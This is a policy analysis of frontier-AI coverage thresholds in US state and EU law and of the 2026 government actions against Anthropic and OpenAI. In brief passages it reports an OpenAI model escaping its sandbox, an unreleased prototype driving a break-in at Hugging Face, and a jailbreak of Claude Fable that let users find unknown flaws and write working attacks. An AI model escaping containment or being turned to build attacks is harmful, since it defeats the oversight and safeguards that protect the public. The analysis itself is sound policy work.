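| Small lab with a distilled model | 5 × 10^24 | $20 million | $15 million | $40 million |
| Trading firm that uses its model only internally | 3 × 10^26 | $8 billion | $700 million | $1.5 billion |
| Foreign open-weight lab | 6 × 10^25 | $200 million | $120 million | $400 million |

Applying the tests gives these results:

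| Developer | EU AI Act | The three state laws | ARI | $1 billion line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | Yes | All duties | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up | Yes | Lighter duties | Yes | Yes |
| Small lab | Only if the Commission designates its model | No | No | No |
| Trading firm | Unclear | All duties | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight lab | Yes | No | No | No |

The start-up shows the flaw in using revenue as a test. Its model is one of the largest in the world, but the company has hardly begun selling it, so the state laws don't require it to publish a safety framework or summarize its risk assessments. It must still report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish a short report with each release, covering such things as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. If it kept the model for internal use, it wouldn't have to publish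 even the short report.

New York's original test would have covered this start-up. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the version the governor first signed applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the 2026 amendment replaced that spending test with California's revenue test. The change made New York's law more consistent with California's, but the law no longer covers companies that raise billions of dollars before they earn much revenue.

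None of the tests covers the small lab unless the Commission intervenes. The lab trained its model on the answers of a leader's model and got close to the frontier for about $7 million of compute. The original RAISE Act had a clause for distilled models that cost more than $5 million, but it wouldn't have covered this lab, which hadn't spent $100 million in total. The clause would mainly have covered large developers' small models, such as o1-mini.

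The Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's text of the Act. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data and capabilities, and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU use it. The Commission can therefore reach a small lab, but only after someone notices its model. California's legislature passed SB 53 despite recognizing a gap in its coverage. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future.

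Leaving out the small lab may be tolerable for some purposes. The lab can only copy a model that a leader has already released, so officials who studied the original would have some idea of what the copy could do. But the copy may have the original's skills without its safeguards, and nobody has to test for that.

One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples is a trading firm that develops a powerful model and uses it to make money on the financial markets. The state laws' heavier duties cover internal use, so they apply to this firm, but only because trading has brought it so much revenue. A firm with the same model and $400 million in revenue would face almost none of those duties. ARI's proposal avoids this problem by basing coverage on spending and defining deployment to include internal use.

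The EU Artificial Intelligence Act is less clear. Its Article 51 covers general-purpose models, a term that excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The firm uses its model for trading, which is none of these, but it never puts the model on the market. One of the Act's recitals says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which could support covering the firm's model.

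The foreign lab is a few months behind the leaders, and only the EU's rules cover it. If its next training run used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would be subject to the lighter duties in the state laws. A division of a large company such as Alibaba would be subject to all the state duties for the same model, because the revenue test counts affiliates. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, even if the developer is in another country. In practice, a state would have trouble even confirming how much compute the lab had used.

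California and New York also require that the developer itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. Someone who downloads a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and retrains it slightly therefore doesn't seem to count as a frontier developer. That is sensible for a hospital adapting a model to its records, but not for someone removing the safeguards and republishing the weights.

### Testing for danger itself

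The example of the small lab suggests instead covering any developer whose model can do something dangerous, but a company might then prefer not to find out whether its model can. Suppose duties costing $50 million apply only if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a thorough test would reveal this ability. Running the test then has an expected cost of $15 million plus the price of the test itself, which the developer can avoid by not testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive not to test especially harmful because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks.

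They also point out that dangerous traits are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts disagree about which traits matter. Tests of hacking ability have since improved, but a threshold based on a good test can still be arbitrary. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, a threshold of a 25% success rate would have covered Claude Mythos Preview and exempted GPT-5.5, though their results differed by only one success in ten attempts.

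A law can weaken the incentive not to look for danger by requiring every developer above a compute threshold to run the tests, and using the results only to decide on further duties. The EU partly does this. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the developer can avoid the extra duties by showing from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject weak evidence. A company that hasn't looked for danger therefore remains covered. It may still be tempted to run easy tests, so the Commission needs staff who can recognize them.

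ARI proposes starting with a definition based on compute and spending, then having the regulator adopt one based on capabilities once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has helped develop a workable version. The later definition would cover small labs with distilled models only if Congress or the regulator also dropped the $100 million spending test.

### Staying under the line

Toner and Fist compare compute thresholds with the American rule that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. A developer could likewise stop training just short of 10^26 FLOP.

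A company already close to the line would lose very little by staying below it. Under the 2022 scaling law, training with 5% less compute than the line instead of 5% more raises the avoidable prediction error by only about 1.5%. The market leader in the example would have to give up almost nine tenths of its training compute, which would raise the error by about 40%. Gaming is therefore more likely among companies in the middle of the field, such as a new competitor deciding how large to make its first big model.

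Dividing the work between two companies may not get a developer out of the law in New York or Illinois, where the definition of a "person" includes a group of people acting in concert. A developer could more simply avoid the law by not disclosing that it had crossed the threshold. New York City's law on hiring algorithms illustrates the risk, because it left employers to decide whether it applied to them. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, only 18 had posted the required audits. Frontier developers are fewer and much easier to watch, but outsiders often can't tell how much compute they have used.

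### Who moves the line

Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, according to Crowell & Moring, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which would nearly double the number each year. The number of companies covered by SB 53, which Brookings put at five to eight, will probably grow more slowly because one company can train many models.

If nobody changes the threshold, the laws will start to cover companies that are nowhere near the frontier. Suppose a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue trains a general-purpose model in 2029 to answer customers and plan deliveries, using just enough compute to cross the threshold. All three states would class the chain as a "large frontier developer", and it would need the same safety framework as OpenAI, even though the start-up with one of the world's largest models in 2026 didn't need one. ARI's test would also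 cover the chain if it spent $100 million on training, but the $1 billion threshold probably wouldn't.

The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold through secondary legislation. The American states have made their definitions harder to change. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly analysis. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

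New York's new office can write rules to carry out the RAISE Act and will recommend changes to the act in yearly reports starting in 2028. Illinois's agency will do the same starting in 2029. Neither seems able to change the figures on its own. ARI proposes that a federal regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and adjust it.

California's first recommendations are due within weeks. Under the statute, the department should aim for tests that a company can apply before training begins, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. The first two criteria favor compute over capability, because a company budgets compute in advance but can't know a model's capability until the model exists. The department must also align the definition with any federal one that fits the law's purposes, but Congress hasn't passed one. If the legislature takes two years to act on the recommendations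 and training compute keeps growing 4.3-fold a year, the largest models will have used about 18 times as much compute when the new figure takes effect as when the department recommended it.

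## How governments use their power over a few companies

A president can gather the heads of the leading AI developers in one room, as Trump did for the White House accord. If there were five thousand developers, a president would have to write a general rule and wait for officials to enforce it. Dealing with only a few companies makes it easier for a government to consult and inspect them, but also to single one out in front of its competitors by rewarding it, threatening it or taking its product off the market.

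In 2026 the Trump administration tried to expel Anthropic from all federal work, forced its two best models offline for more than two weeks, and got OpenAI to hold back a release. It had no statute on frontier AI behind it. Governments have several kinds of power over these companies, and they often overlap:

- **Lawful regulation:** officials use a power that a statute gives them, state their reasons and can lose in court.
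- **Informal pressure:** officials ask for something they haven't legally ordered, and the company agrees because it wants their goodwill or fears what they might do next.
- **Favoritism:** officials treat similar companies differently because of friendship, donations or criticism.
- **Dependence on a supplier:** the government needs something that very few companies make, which gives those companies leverage and gives officials a reason to want control over them.

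Informal pressure can work even when the legal power behind it is doubtful. Suppose officials ask a developer to delay a model by two weeks, which would cost it $100 million. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that refusing would lead to an order costing it $2 billion, the expected cost of refusing is $200 million, so it will agree to the delay. Because the officials then don't need to issue the order, no court examines whether they had the power to do so.

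### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon still signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats these facts as undisputed.

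On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military couldn't do without it.

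Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the transition. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. That could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon as a customer, because the big cloud companies that supply its computing power also work for the military. Hegseth still expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

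Hegseth's formal designations relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on almost every claim on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had exceeded the supply-chain statute. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

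On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2-1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation under the other law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

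The two courts differed most on whether Anthropic could plausibly sabotage its own product. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model once the military has it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version. Anthropic still decides how to train the next version, and tests might miss a hidden tendency to refuse, but the same is true of every developer. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

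The Pentagon's remaining reason was that it distrusted Anthropic. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, but a poor reason to stop a caterer or software company with a military contract from dealing with Anthropic.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. Both results could change. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full Washington court on October 13 to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November.

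The government still needed Anthropic after threatening it. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model by April. An agency that could choose among hundreds of equally good suppliers would have had little reason to threaten Anthropic, and even less to go back to it.

### The June 2 executive order

Mythos Preview's hacking ability also led the White House to draft an order on reviewing frontier models. Trump was due to sign it in front of technology executives on May 21, but canceled, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a version without ceremony on June 2, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

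The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

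The May draft had allowed 90 days. PPC Land reports that Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, though its source for this is a consultant, not an official. The rest seems to have changed little, since *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two versions "nearly identical."

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent." He worried that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, and named Anthropic as an example.

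The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. Officials have since cited this as proof that developers don't need permission to release a model. But the clause limits only that section, and another part of the order preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

### How the government took Fable offline

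On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with more safeguards against misuse. The government had tested Fable and approved its release, according to an unnamed person close to the company quoted in the Miami Herald.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign person could use either of two Anthropic models. The requirement applied both abroad and in the United States, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone.

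The letter relied on two export-control provisions, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a license when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used the second provision to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

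It is also doubtful that using Fable counts as an export, because customers never receive the model's weights. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software wasn't an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power.

The government's best argument is that foreign competitors can use a model's answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough, because the export rules don't treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as releasing it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may not decide the question.

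Accounts of the danger differ. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details and that officials had described only a narrow trick, asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the trick revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. Press reports summarized by Mayer Brown describe a more serious way past the safeguards, one that let users find unknown flaws and write working attacks. A US company had reportedly warned officials about it.

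The process was quick and involved few people. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but Amodei resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. One department could therefore remove a product that Anthropic said reached hundreds of millions of people.

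On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick noted in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Anthropic announced that it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and would assign research teams to the government's concerns. The June 2 order had made such access voluntary, but Anthropic made this promise while trying to get its best products back on sale.

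### Whether officials control releases

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on June 26 but said it didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default" (Fortune (2026)). It released the model to the public on July 9, after more government tests.

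An unnamed source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light." A White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The official was right about the law. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a request, and Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure the relevant parts of the government had approved the model. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Fable order, so fear may not have been its main reason for agreeing.

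When the European Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model, the company said it needed permission from the US government, according to people cited by CNBC, whose report PPC Land summarizes.

In August ARI wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." The claim about unspecified criteria is well supported, since the NSA's threshold is classified and the Fable letter gave no specific reason. The public record doesn't show that this happens regularly. In one of the two well-documented cases, the government forced a company to withdraw models it had already released, and in the other it delayed a general release by about two weeks. There may have been other cases, since a company that agrees quietly has little reason to tell anyone.

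Controlling releases also did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, where most of the activity came from an unreleased prototype. Officials were negotiating over which customers could use one OpenAI model while another was escaping its sandbox.

### Three federal proposals and an emergency power

Three proposals in Congress would give the government an explicit power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, the department that stopped Fable. None had become law by early December 2026. The table compares them with the emergency power that ARI proposed in August.

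| Proposal | Power to stop a model | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Government can block dangerous models | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Evaluations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government can block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others |
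| ARI | Emergency order, which lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court | Binding minimum standards for safety frameworks |

The MONITOR Act would change what happens when the government does nothing. If developers need approval, a slow or understaffed regulator stops a model by not answering, whereas if the government only has the power to block releases, the model can go ahead unless officials act. Requiring approval is safer if a release could do irreversible harm, but it gives officials more leverage over a company they dislike, because they can delay its model without justifying a refusal.

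The FRONTIER Act has a different weakness. Without binding safety standards, officials would have fewer criteria for deciding whether a model was too dangerous, and a court would have fewer for reviewing their decision.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills that would put government evaluators inside the companies. Evaluators there might have noticed what OpenAI's agents were doing in June. But most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months. By then, models' time horizons would have doubled five times at the rate METR measured.

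Any government power to block needs a fast appeal process. Anthropic waited almost six months for Lin's final ruling on the Pentagon's designation, and the Fable controls lasted under three weeks. Even a company with a winning case can lose a whole product cycle waiting for an ordinary lawsuit to end, so it will usually make a deal.

ARI's emergency power is designed to be quick for both sides. It would work like this:

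1. A senior official in an office named by the statute orders a developer to stop training a model, using it internally or offering it to customers. The order takes effect immediately.
2. The order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.
3. If the government does ask, the order stays in force while the court considers the case on a fast schedule, but lapses if the court doesn't rule by a fixed deadline.
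4. To win, the government needs substantial evidence that severe harm is happening or imminent. The losing side can appeal.

Under these rules, the Fable order would have expired at 5:21 p.m. on Monday, June 15, unless Commerce had gone to court. Going to court would have kept Fable offline for longer, but officials would have had to show a judge their evidence. A working method of getting past the safeguards to build new attacks might have been enough, but a few minor flaws that other models could also find probably would not have been.

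The court would be a weaker check if judges deferred to the government on national security. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, partly because it didn't want to manage how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict. ARI's evidence requirement would make it harder for judges to defer, but a judge with three days' notice may still hesitate to overrule officials who say that lives are at risk. Officials could also threaten to use the emergency power without issuing an order.

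### Discretion and fixed rules

Dean Ball, who has worked in Trump's White House, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that frontier developers now need the government's explicit approval in practice, whatever the June 2 order says. He thinks Anthropic was naive to release Fable during its fight with the Pentagon, but he also thinks officials judged a technical question with little time or technical context and with a prejudice against the company. Ball had signed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case, though he describes himself as predisposed to sympathize with the administration.

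There is some evidence of favoritism. In the spring, Sacks said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for releasing it widely. Weeks later, the government shut down Anthropic's public model over a technique that Anthropic said revealed nothing GPT-5.5 couldn't find. Trump had also called Anthropic a "Radical Left" company in the order that Lin found to be illegal retaliation.

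But the administration also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and a source told Axios that it did so because the model had abilities like those of Mythos. OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got an order, possibly because Anthropic had turned down an earlier request. That would be less worrying than political revenge, but the penalty would still have depended on how cooperative the company was as well as how dangerous its model was.

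Discretion can also make officials too lenient. A government that can stop a critic's model without giving reasons can also allow a supporter's dangerous model, and the public is less likely to hear about it because no product disappears. Companies would have good reason to spend money on gaining allies in Washington instead of on safety. They might also be less open about what their models can do. Anthropic told the government and the public how dangerous Mythos was, and within months the government had used that danger as a reason to stop it.

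The argument for discretion is that nobody can list every danger in advance, and a regulator that must consult the public before acting can't respond quickly to a newly discovered jailbreak. ARI makes this argument for the emergency power it proposes, but expects officials to need it rarely because safety frameworks would already specify when a developer must stop.

Speed matters most in deciding whether a particular model is dangerous. Congress can settle beforehand what counts as dangerous, who makes the decision and how a company can appeal, so speed matters much less for those questions. Ball similarly notes that the Food and Drug Administration can refuse a drug, but the law limits its grounds for doing so, and it has to explain its decision in writing and allow appeals. Anthropic also says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent,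 fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

Congress could add a rule of equal treatment. If officials stopped one company's model because of a technique, they would have to try it on competing models within a few days and publish the results once it was safe. With only five major US developers, the testing would take little time. The rule would have settled much of the argument over Fable, and it would be useful for safety even if officials had no favorites, because a technique that works on one model often works on others.

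### China's control of its developers

China's government has more formal power over its developers than the US government does. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The assessment is largely about content, including whether a chatbot's answers threaten the Communist Party's authority. The rules exempt models that aren't offered to the public, so they too wouldn't have covered a prototype like the one OpenAI was testing.

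Chinese officials use informal pressure as well, sometimes for industrial reasons. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of Nvidia's, and that technical problems with the Huawei chips then delayed the model.

American and Chinese developers differ most in what they can do when they disagree with their government. Anthropic published its objections to the Fable order on the day it received it, and it has won against the Pentagon in one of two courts. A Chinese developer that criticized its government as openly would take a much greater risk, and it would have to bring any lawsuit before judges who answer to the Communist Party.
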